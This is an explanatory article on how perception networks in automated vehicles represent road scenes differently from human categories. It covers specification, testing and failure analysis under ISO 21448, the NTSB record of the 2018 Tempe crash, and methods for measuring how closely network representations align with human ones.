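# Specifying and testing perception systems that do not represent scenes as people do

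## Two ways of describing the same road scene

Automated vehicles depend on perception networks, which are neural networks trained to turn sensor data into descriptions of the surroundings, such as the class and position of each nearby object. The engineers who specify and test these networks describe the surroundings in human categories such as "pedestrian", "night" and "rain". A network computes with numbers shaped by training, and those numbers need not correspond to the engineers' categories. Most research on this mismatch concerns road traffic, where a missed or misread object can kill someone.

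### The engineer's description

In 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. An engineer would break the scene into parts: a straight road without a crossing, an adult on foot, a bicycle beside her, darkness, dry weather, and movement from left to right at walking pace. This is a semantic description, which uses human categories, and its length depends on its use. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), written at the supplier Bosch, gives the example of an intersection. Someone working on planning needs the traffic lights, lanes, road geometry and road users, while someone working on a camera component also needs the illumination, the weather, and the colour and texture of the objects.

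Engineers use the same vocabulary to set the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they intend a system to operate. The car industry's commonly accepted definition, from the standard SAE J3016, covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. An ODD might read "urban roads, up to 50 km/h, day and night, no snow". The pedestrian with the bicycle falls inside that ODD, although none of its terms mentions her.

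A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check. "The vehicle shall notice pedestrians at night" is too vague. "For every pedestrian within 50 metres, the network shall output a box of class 'pedestrian' that overlaps the true outline by at least half, in 99 of 100 frames" is much better, though it still leaves open who counts as a pedestrian. Verification means showing that a specification holds, either by a proof that covers a whole set of inputs or by a statistical test on a sample. Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) uses "testing" to cover both verification, which addresses problems engineers already know or can foresee, and validation, which looks for unknown ones.

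All of this assumes some link between the words and the measurements. Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, proposed that developers write the link down. For a robot that patrols a factory, their two-column table pairs "person" with a person-shaped blob in an infrared camera's line of sight, and "equipment" with an obstacle that a knee-high laser scan detects and that is not a wall. The developer can then list the known failures of each measurement (for the laser, tall, skinny objects and bright daylight) and write a test for each failure. In a perception network, the link is learned in training, which leaves no readable entry for the second column.

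### From pixels to a labelled box

A colour camera outputs the night scene as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A frame of 1,280 by 800 pixels holds about 3.1 million numbers. (A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, outputs a cloud of points in space instead.) *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced the object detector DETR, a convenient example of how a system processes such a frame.

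DETR's first stage condenses the frame into a coarser grid, with one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels and typically 2,048 numbers in each cell. For this frame that makes 1,000 cells and some two million numbers. The network then reduces the numbers per cell and passes them to a transformer, which combines the content of each cell with that of all the others and produces a fixed set of output vectors, many more than the objects in a typical frame. The numbers that a network computes internally for an input are its representation of that input; written as a single vector, a representation is also called an embedding. The stages that compute it form the encoder. (The DETR paper uses that word more narrowly, for one half of the transformer.)

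The head is the small final part that turns the representation into an output. DETR's head uses each output vector to compute a box (centre, height and width) and a probability for every class on a fixed list, plus "no object". For the night scene, a good output would be one box with a high probability for "person", another with a high probability for "bicycle", and "no object" for nearly all the other vectors.

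The developers never write down what any of those two million numbers should stand for. They collect images, and people annotate each image with a class and a box for every object. Training then adjusts the network's weights, about 41 million of them in the basic version of DETR, so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the annotations. DETR's training procedure first pairs each annotated object with one prediction, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost, and then adds up

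$$L = \sum_i \left[ -\log p_i(c_i) + \mathbb{1}_{\{c_i \neq \varnothing\}}\, L_{\text{box}}(b_i, \hat{b}_i) \right]$$

Here $c_i$ is the annotated class, with $\varnothing$ for "no object", and $p_i(c_i)$ is the probability that the network assigns to that class. The box term counts only for real objects. It grows as the predicted box $\hat{b}_i$ differs more from the annotated box $b_i$ in position and size and overlaps it less. If the network gives "person" a probability of 0.9 for the woman with the bicycle, the first term adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3, and the next training step adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

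The loss formula contains only classes and boxes. It has no term for legs, wheels, darkness or pushing, so two networks with quite different internal numbers can reach the same loss. Abrecht and colleagues argue that this matters for safety because designers mostly do not determine which features a network extracts, people mostly cannot interpret those features, and two implementations with equal performance can have completely different weaknesses. Learned features may still resemble human ones. When DETR's developers plotted the image regions that its last stage uses, they found mostly the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. However, they had not specified this in training and learned it only by inspecting the finished network.

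### The distribution of the world and the distribution of the data

Whether test data are representative also depends on which description is used. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD distribution from the sensor data distribution. The ODD distribution, $\mathcal{O}_{\mathcal{W}}$, describes how often properties $\mathcal{W}$ of the world (weather, road features, kinds of road user) occur. The sensor data distribution, $\mathcal{S}^k_{(\mathcal{X},\mathcal{Y}|\mathcal{W})}$, describes how often particular inputs $\mathcal{X}$ from sensor $k$ (pixels or points) occur together with labels $\mathcal{Y}$, given those properties. "Pedestrian with bicycle, night, dry road" is a single entry in the ODD distribution. In a camera's sensor data distribution, it corresponds to a vast number of images that differ in the headlamp beam, the woman's coat, the exposure time and the sensor noise. A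 camera and a lidar on the same car usually share an ODD distribution but have different sensor data distributions.

Engineers plan data collection with the ODD distribution in mind, while the network learns from samples of the sensor data distribution. A change in the world affects both, but an ageing sensor, a new camera model or a switch to synthetic images can shift the sensor data while the semantic description stays true. Longer descriptions do not solve this problem, because the possible pixel-level combinations are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that the ODD distribution can only be a coarse approximation of the relevant part of the world.

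Their example of a changing world is the electric scooter. Nobody foresaw this kind of road user, and many detection datasets contain none, so a network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) reports results for YOLOv3, a widely used detector trained on a general image collection with 80 object classes. It found 140 of the 171 e-scooter riders in 276 street images and labelled them all "person". In the same images it found only 622 of 985 pedestrians, so the absence of a category for riders did not make them especially hard to find. However, the images came from close encounters with scooters, which may have made the riders easier to detect.

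*MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) points out that an e-scooter rider can look like a pedestrian from a distance but travel about as fast as a cyclist. The label "person" is strictly correct for the rider, but it leads to an error if another part of the vehicle treats anyone labeled "person" as moving at walking pace.

New labels fix this particular fault, but only after someone has noticed the missing category. Apurv and colleagues enlarged each "person" box to three times its width and one and a quarter times its height to include the scooter, then trained a second network on about 19,000 of these cut-outs. That network recognised 127 of the 140 riders. Rasch and Pai built a dataset in Gothenburg with a separate class for e-scooter riders and trained three current detectors on it. All three scored higher on that class than on pedestrians, cyclists, parked bicycles or parked scooters.

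### Three mismatches within one claim

Willers and colleagues, whose list of safety concerns Abrecht and colleagues later revised, write that people analyse a system's weaknesses on a semantic level. People read a difficult scene as a combination of lighting, the types and positions of objects, and the behaviour of the people and vehicles in it. With a deep neural network, the problem shifts to the level of the data, such as the pixel values of an image, so the causes of failure are not necessarily intuitive to people.

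Willers and colleagues offer this as a premise, without an experiment of their own. In places they overstate it, for example by saying that networks look at the data itself and not at semantic content. But the annotations are semantic, and training pulls the outputs towards human categories on every annotated image. It is still uncertain how the network behaves on images that resemble none of the annotated ones, or that resemble them in the wrong respect. The premise also covers three situations that need different remedies.

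A network can assign the same labels as a person would but rely on different features. Abrecht and colleagues cite a case in which researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey and the detector then classified the monkey as a person, presumably because guitars had mostly appeared with people in the training images. A network for night driving might similarly come to depend on street lamps if most of the pedestrians in its night-time training images stood under one, and then fail on an unlit stretch of road. Adding a class would not help, since "person" is already one of its classes.

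The e-scooter rider illustrates a missing category. A detector may use sensible features, such as a head above a torso above legs, and still have no correct class to output. Detectors commonly compute class probabilities with softmax, a function that makes them add up to one over a fixed list, so all the probability goes to classes on that list whatever is in front of the camera. Abrecht and colleagues object that this presumes a closed world, whereas new kinds of road user can appear.

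The woman with the bicycle raises the matter of boundaries. A network can have the categories "pedestrian" and "cyclist" and divide them at a different place from the one the engineer had in mind, because the people who annotated its training data did so. The rules in use differ a good deal:

- In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), a "person" is anyone who would primarily rely on their legs to move, expressly including people who push a bicycle. *InfraParis* (2023) has the same rule for bicycles.
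- In *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a lidar dataset, a "bicyclist" is anyone who rides a bicycle or stands within arm's reach of one. Read literally, that makes the woman a bicyclist, although the definition of "person" in the same dataset covers humans who move on their own legs.
- Rasch and Pai had their annotators mark two objects, a pedestrian and a bicycle.
- The annotators of LLVIP, a collection of visible-light and infrared images, put riders and pedestrians alike into a single class "person", according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets.

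Networks trained on different datasets among these five could give different answers for the night scene, and each network would be correct according to its training labels. The choice of classes also depends on the sensor. SemanticKITTI has no separate class for riders because a single lidar scan has too few points to distinguish the rider from the vehicle.

People do not agree perfectly even when they follow a common rule. Three annotators independently labelled 258 of Rasch and Pai's images, and their agreement on classes was 0.82 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was highest for e-scooter riders, at 0.94, and lowest for parked scooters, at 0.73. Annotators also make plain mistakes. The 2025 survey includes an image from the EuroCity Persons dataset in which an annotator labelled a scooter rider as a pedestrian and left out the scooter. Human labels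 are therefore somewhat unreliable, and a network that departs from them is not always wrong.

Engineers can seldom tell from a wrong output which mismatch produced it. One of the detectors that Rasch and Pai trained correctly found pedestrians pushing bicycles but sometimes added a second box for a cyclist. The boundary between the two categories could be misplaced, or the network may treat any wheel next to a leg as evidence of cycling. Rasch and Pai instead suspect the processing step that is supposed to delete duplicate boxes. An engineer can check a boundary in the annotation rules and look for a missing category in the list of classes, but neither document records which features the network uses.

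## How the mismatch affects requirements, tests and failure analysis

Engineers argue that a vehicle function is safe by writing requirements for it, testing it against those requirements and analysing how it could fail. All three steps use human categories, and a perception network makes each step difficult in a different way.

### From a triggering condition to hazardous behaviour

Car makers usually handle safety through ISO 26262, a functional safety standard that concentrates on faults such as a broken sensor or a software error. A network can miss a pedestrian without any such fault, even with the camera working and the computer executing every instruction correctly. ISO 21448, published in a preliminary version in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, covers such failures under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

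The standard describes a chain of causes. A functional insufficiency is a limitation of a fault-free system that can lead to a wrong output. A triggering condition is a circumstance that activates this limitation. The wrong output, called an output insufficiency, may then contribute to hazardous vehicle behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues add "safety concern" to the start of the chain, meaning the source of a functional insufficiency in a network.

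Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a new kind of road sign that requires drivers to stop. The safety concern is that the training data contained no similar signs. The triggering condition is the sign at the roadside, the output insufficiency is the failure to recognise it, and the hazardous behaviour is driving on. If the network mistakes the new sign for another one that also requires a stop, the error does not lead to hazardous behaviour. An attacker's sticker on an ordinary stop sign can cause the same wrong output but needs a different remedy, so they recommend that engineers start from the sources of errors rather than the errors themselves.

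ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether engineers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in operation to check that estimate and find new risks. This scheme works well for scenarios that nobody has thought of, but less well when a scenario such as "pedestrian, night, dry road" is already known and the network fails on some images of it for a reason that nobody has described. Abrecht and colleagues reported in 2024 that the idea of safety concerns had already influenced ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on artificial intelligence in road vehicles that was then still in preparation.

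### Nine concerns become fourteen

Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns in 2020, numbered SC-1 to SC-9. The 2024 revision keeps six of them, widens or divides three, and adds two. It groups the resulting fourteen by origin.

| Origin | Kept from 2020 | Widened, divided or added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Change in the world over time (SC-2) | Limits on specifying the ODD; insufficient coverage of the ODD (both from SC-1) |
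| Data | Leakage between training and test data (SC-7); poor labels (SC-8) | Data biases; mismatch between development data and the domain of use (both from SC-1) |
| Network | Incomprehensibility (SC-3); brittleness (SC-6) | Difficulty of quantifying uncertainty (from SC-5); side effects of the model-building process (new) |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions in rare cases (SC-4) | Evaluation that ignores safety (from SC-9); misalignment of intention, specification and implementation (new) |

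The largest change is to SC-1, which stated that the development data may not approximate the real world well. It became four concerns because systems engineers deal with an incomplete ODD, while the people who prepare the data deal with a switch to another camera model. The concern about model building is new because the 2020 list treated training as a black box. Abrecht and colleagues now want developers to justify choices such as the loss function, since adversarial training, for instance, can make a network more resistant to attacks but less accurate on ordinary images.

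Both lists came from expert discussion, and neither measures how often a given concern leads to a wrong output. Some of the concerns would remain even if a network used exactly the engineers' categories. Near-identical video frames in the training and test sets would inflate the score of any learned system, and sensors would still age. The mismatch most directly affects the concerns about specifying the ODD, rare cases, incomprehensibility and misalignment.

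### Requirements

Developers use networks for perception because, as Willers and colleagues point out, nobody can specify the data representation of a pedestrian, in all its varieties, well enough for a rule-based algorithm to recognise every one. If each of the 3.1 million colour values in the night scene's frame can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has about 7.4 million digits. Most of these frames are noise, but no one can write a rule that picks out the ones that show a pedestrian.

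The requirement therefore stays at the semantic level, and the data must cover the details it leaves out. Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording in real traffic under varied conditions, rather than on a test track or in a simulator, so that these details vary at random. A project can meet the requirement "works at night" on paper by collecting night images, without anyone examining what the network learns from the position of the street lamps in them.

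The loss function is another partial specification, and often a poor one for safety. The classification loss described earlier is 2.3 when the network gives "person" a probability of 0.1, whether the remaining probability goes to "cyclist" or to "road", although the second error is far more dangerous. Developers can weight such errors more heavily, but they have to show that the new weights have not made the network worse elsewhere.

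### Properties that engineers can state formally

Formal verification requires engineers to write the desired property in mathematics. They give a verification tool that property and models of the system and its environment, and the tool returns either a proof or a counterexample. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the properties that researchers had written for networks. Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification of a task that mimics human perception, although engineers can state precisely what the whole vehicle must do, such as keep a minimum distance from obstacles.

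Most of the properties that remain are partial. The best studied is local robustness, which concerns small changes to one given input $x$:

$$[\mu(\delta) < \beta \,\wedge\, \delta \in \Delta] \;\Rightarrow\; f_w(x+\delta) \notin T(x)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixel values, $\Delta$ the set of changes under consideration, $\mu(\delta)$ the size of the change and $\beta$ a limit on that size. The network is $f_w$, and $T(x)$ is the set of outputs an attacker wants, for example every class except the correct one. For an image of the woman with the bicycle, the formula requires that no sufficiently small change to the pixels turns "person" into something else. A tool can check this without a definition of a person, because an annotator has already labelled the image. The result applies only to that image and slightly changed versions of it.

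The property is hard to extend to all images. Seshia and colleagues give a global version in which any two sufficiently close inputs must produce similar outputs. If "similar" means "the same class", no useful classifier can satisfy it over the full range of pixel values. A series of small steps leads from any image to any other, so every image would have to receive the same class. Engineers would have to exempt the region around each class boundary, but they cannot specify in pixels where the boundary between a pedestrian and a cyclist should run.

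Other properties on their list suit some tasks better than others:

- An input-output relation, $\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x,y)$, guarantees a condition $Q$ on the output $y$ whenever the input satisfies $P$. Published examples restrict $P$ and $Q$ to certain kinds of geometric region.
- Semantic invariance requires the same output for all members of a group of inputs. A car detector's answer should not change when the car appears larger or further to the left.
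- Monotonicity requires the output to follow an ordering of the inputs. This suits loan applications, where a higher income should never count against the applicant, but the pixels of a street scene have no comparably meaningful order.

The list also includes fairness, assumptions about the input distribution, coverage criteria for tests, properties of networks with memory, and properties of the training algorithm. Seshia and colleagues also distinguish trace properties, which a tool can check from a single run of the system, from hyperproperties, which require comparing several runs. Local robustness around one fixed image is a trace property. Global robustness, invariance and monotonicity are hyperproperties, but they compare only two runs at a time, so verifying them is in theory not much harder than verifying trace properties.

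To connect these formulas with road scenes, Seshia and colleagues propose semantic robustness. They introduce a space $S$ of scene descriptions, covering road users, their properties and the road, and a rendering procedure $R$ that turns a description $s$ into an input $x$. Similar descriptions should then lead to similar outputs:

$$\forall s,s',x,x'.\; [s \approx_S s' \wedge R(s)=x \wedge R(s')=x'] \;\Rightarrow\; f_w(x) \approx f_w(x')$$

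This comes closest to what an engineer would want to prove, and it moves the mismatch into $R$. The procedure needs further parameters for everything a description omits. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge these parameters but leave them out of the formula. The rendered images must also resemble real ones in the respects that matter to the network. Willers and colleagues warn that synthetic images can look realistic to people but differ so much from camera images at the data level that the test results are meaningless. In 2018, Seshia and colleagues described work on such description spaces as very preliminary.

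### Choosing tests

Rare situations are hard to test even without the mismatch. A team would need a practically impossible number of driving hours to encounter all of them by chance. If the team deliberately adds them to the test set, the test score no longer predicts performance on the road, because that prediction assumes that training images, test images and later inputs are independent samples from one distribution. A separate test set for rare situations avoids this statistical problem.

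The team must still decide what to put in it, which is the core of concern SC-4. Willers and colleagues hold that engineers can hardly identify in advance which situations are rare and critical for the network, because a situation that people find unusual may be easy for it and an ordinary one may be hard. Abrecht and colleagues likewise note that a rare case is not always difficult, even if it was missing from the development data. The e-scooter results partly support this, since a detector with no class for e-scooter riders still found most of them. Conversely, a changed patch of pixels in an everyday street scene can be a rare case for the network without appearing in any description of the scene.

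For foreseeable problems, Willers and colleagues recommend targeted tests. One source of tests is a large catalogue of known critical situations, which other researchers produced by adapting HAZOP, a standard procedure for finding malfunctions in complex systems, to computer vision. Another option is search-based testing, which systematically varies ODD factors such as rain and brightness to find combinations on which the network fails. Both methods depend on someone having named the relevant factors. Willers and colleagues conclude that engineers can find unforeseeable problems only by chance, through randomly collected field data, and that such data will never cover the whole problem space.

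Common test scores make it harder still to notice a problem. They average over all objects, so a pedestrian 500 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h counts as much as one directly in front of it. A network that misses many distant people may therefore be safer than its score suggests. Conversely, the score can overstate safety if the test set consists mainly of large, unobstructed objects, because it can hide failures on difficult ones. Scores for single frames also do not account for timing. Tracking software can bridge one missed frame, but missing a pedestrian in several consecutive frames is much more serious.

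### Tracing a failure to its cause

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as "the vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian", and splits it into possible causes. Engineers split each cause again until they reach basic events they can prevent, monitor or assign a probability to. The branch for a dead camera might end at a loose connector, but the branch for a perception network ends at "the network did not output a pedestrian", and the next level down consists of millions of weights. Concern SC-3 is that engineers often cannot name the causes below that point.

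The mismatch also complicates common cause analysis, which engineers use to check whether one event could defeat two safeguards that are supposed to be independent, such as a camera network and a lidar network. They can check whether the networks share a power supply, but it is much harder to establish whether both depend on a person's legs being visible, because nobody chose the features the networks use.

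The features are unfamiliar, and Abrecht and colleagues add that the large number of neurons and non-linear steps obscures how those features produce an output, which leaves engineers mostly with statistical tests on a black box.

Willers and colleagues suggest some measures that partly help. Developers can highlight the image regions that most influenced an output, or train the network to output object attributes as well as classes. Neither technique allows an analytical proof of safety, and developers must first show that the explanations are trustworthy. Teams can also annotate test images with properties such as weather and clothing and search the failures for patterns, but this search finds patterns only in the annotated properties.

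### Equal scores, different failures

Abrecht and colleagues draw on earlier work that distinguishes between intended, specified and implemented behaviour. In conventional software, a programmer writes code from the specification, so a reviewer can compare the two line by line. In a network, the data, the architecture and the loss function serve as most of the specification, and training produces the implementation. A network can therefore fail to fulfil the intention "notice everyone on the road" for two reasons. The data represent that intention incompletely, and many different networks fit the data equally well.

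Researchers call this second problem underspecification. For example, in a hypothetical test with 1,000 pedestrians, 40 of them on unlit roads, two networks each miss 30. The first depends on street lamps, and all 30 pedestrians it misses are on unlit roads. The second misses 3 in 100 whatever the lighting. On a route where half the pedestrians are on unlit roads, the first would miss about 38 in 100, while the second would still miss 3.

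An engineer who thinks of lighting can split the test results by lighting and see the difference at once. Engineers can't do this if a network's misses share only some combination of contrast and texture that nobody has a word for. Further testing narrows the gap between intention and implementation, but the tests come from the same incomplete description of the world. Abrecht and colleagues therefore want developers to count the incompleteness of the analysis itself as part of the remaining risk.

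### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash in Tempe, published an unusually detailed record of how one automated driving system classified one person. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped with its own developmental driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The dry, lit urban road, the speed of 45 mph (72 km/h) and the late hour were all within Uber's limits for testing.

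The system classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted a path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

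The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
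| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

She walked steadily across the road the whole time, but only the system's last two predictions put her in the car's path. Each time the system changed her class, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. When the class held long enough for a new prediction, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the system had only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of movement to use, and the goal it assigned to the class was along the lane. At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

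In the record, the system never classifies her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her observed speed, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian continuously. The NTSB summarises this as a design that did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

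The mismatch explains part of this sequence. A person pushing a bicycle lies near the boundary between two human categories, and the system's output switched back and forth among the wrong ones. The prediction software then treated each output as if it had the word's full human meaning, including how such road users normally move. According to the table, the classifications came from radar and lidar. These sensors do not rely on street lighting, so darkness, which a person would probably mention first, may have had little to do with the classifications. However, NTSB did not examine the classifier's internal features, so the record does not show what made the categories unstable. In one passage, NTSB attributes the missing classification to the absence of a crosswalk, but it does not explain how the location could have affected whether the system recognised a person.

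Much of what went wrong came from Uber's engineering decisions rather than from learned features. The engineers had the system discard earlier positions and gave pedestrians no crossing goal. Because they feared false alarms, they also programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking. If braking at full permitted strength would make a collision less severe but not prevent it, the system was programmed to brake less hard. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

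The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

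After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, the new version correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the new version also contained other changes and classified her correctly, the simulation does not show whether keeping the earlier positions would have been enough if her classification had kept changing.

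The crash is also weak evidence for concern SC-4, the claim that engineers cannot identify a network's critical situations in advance. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported people crossing between junctions, and their training covered jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk. Its engineers could have described the missing test in one sentence, as an adult pushing a bicycle across a main road at night, away from any crosswalk.

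## Measuring how network representations differ from human categories

The NTSB's record of the Tempe crash lists the system's outputs but not the features that led to them. Psychologists have a similar problem. They can't observe a person's categories directly, so they infer them from what the person groups together, which mistakes they make and which differences they fail to notice. Researchers have adapted these tests to measure how much a network's categories differ from people's. The tests don't require a list of human terms, unlike concept probes, which are small classifiers that check a representation for one named property.

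### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. To get a network's answer, researchers feed it the same images and take each image's representation as a vector, usually from one of the last layers. They compute the dot product of each pair of vectors, which is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network's answer matches the person's, and guessing would give 33%.

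Suppose three images show a woman pushing a bicycle, a man walking and a man riding a bicycle, and most people pick the rider as the odd one out because the other two are on foot. If the network's dot products are 4 for the two people on foot, 7 for the two people with bicycles and 3 for the two men, its odd one out is the walking man, which counts as a mismatch. A single triplet is weak evidence, but thousands of them show which properties weigh most in each representation.

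The largest collection of human similarity judgements contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about the 1,854 everyday objects in the THINGS database. Because people disagree, even a perfect model of how people judge similarity would match only about two thirds of the answers.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) examined whether the mismatch depends on how general the categories are. They collected a set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets contained broadly different things, some contained things from one category, and some tested the boundary between categories. The networks included ordinary image classifiers, networks trained without labels and networks trained on images with text. The table gives the percentage of matching answers before and after extra training on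 human similarity judgements.

| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Boundary between categories | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

A network can score higher than the figure in the last column because its answers are compared with the majority's, and a typical person disagrees with the majority fairly often.

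Before the extra training, most networks handled the boundary triplets about as well as people, but on broad categories a standard classifier scored only 36%, barely better than guessing. Its representation placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that standard training objectives do not adequately capture how categories nest inside larger ones. This fits the loss function described earlier, which contains nothing about which classes belong together. A road-scene network could therefore separate "pedestrian" from "cyclist" on familiar images and still not group people together as distinct from street furniture. This would matter most for a kind of road user that the class list omits.

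### Similarity across a whole set of images

Representational similarity analysis compares all pairs of images at once. Researchers make one table of pairwise similarities from human judgements and another from the network's vectors, then correlate the two:

$$r = \operatorname{corr}\left(S^{\text{human}}_{ij},\; S^{\text{network}}_{ij}\right), \quad i<j$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, and the condition $i<j$ counts each pair once. The 1,854 THINGS objects form about 1.7 million pairs. A value of 1 means the two sets of similarities have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Some researchers correlate ranks instead of values, so only the order of the pairs matters.

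A single number cannot identify which properties the two sides share. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, therefore treated a network like a participant in the odd-one-out task. They used the 4.7 million human judgements and derived 20 million more from VGG-16, an image classifier that neuroscientists often study, using 24,102 photographs of the same objects. From each set of judgements, they estimated a small number of dimensions that best predicted the choices. To make the dimensions easier to interpret, they allowed no negative values and favoured solutions in which each object scores on only a few dimensions.

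The human answers yielded 68 dimensions and the network's answers 70. Two raters judged whether each dimension was visual, such as "round" or "green", semantic, such as "related to food", or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while VGG-16 and four other networks consistently had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, still showed a visual bias, but a smaller one than the other networks.

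The correlation between the two similarity tables was 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The best-matched single dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even these differed. In one dimension related to animals, the network gave very low values to some images of animals and high values to cages and mesh, presumably because cages appear with animals in many training photographs.

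Mahner and colleagues had already checked the network's dimensions with three common inspection methods. They highlighted the image regions that drove a dimension, generated new images that maximised it, and altered the colour, shape or background of existing images. All three methods largely supported the labels people had given the dimensions, and the discrepancies appeared only in the direct comparison with human data. An engineer could easily make the same mistake by labelling a feature "pedestrian" when it responds to legs.

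They also found that in a sizable fraction of triplets, the network and people chose the same odd one out but relied on very different dimensions. Odd-one-out accuracy can therefore make a network's representation look more human than it is.

Both measures also depend on which layer researchers choose. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that similarity to human behaviour peaked in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of transformers trained on pairs of images and text. So a low score for one layer does not rule out a more human-like representation elsewhere in the same network.

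*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared networks with brain scans of people who were looking at images. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 dimensions, those it shared most widely with other networks, had little effect on its similarity to the brain. A high brain-similarity score thus depends very little on whatever is peculiar to one network, and those peculiarities may well cause an unexpected failure. Similarity to human judgements seems to draw on more of the representation, since Mahner and colleagues needed 40 dimensions to capture 95% of that similarity.

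### Errors on the same images

Error consistency requires only a list of right and wrong answers, so it works on any network whose outputs are available. Two observers, who can be people or networks, classify the same images. The calculation corrects their agreement for the amount that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

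The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would produce if their errors were independent.

If both observers are 90% accurate, they are both right by chance on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, which makes an expected agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 85%, then

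$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

If two observers each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 images, an agreement of 85% means that they share 25 errors, compared with the 10 expected by chance. A $\kappa$ of 1 would mean that they share all 100. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for observers of equal accuracy, a $\kappa$ of 0.17 results if the second observer copies the first on 17% of the images and answers independently on the rest.

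Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced this measure to compare people with networks. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Sixteen convolutional networks classified the same images. Nearly everyone recognises clear photographs, so most of the images were silhouettes, line drawings or "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

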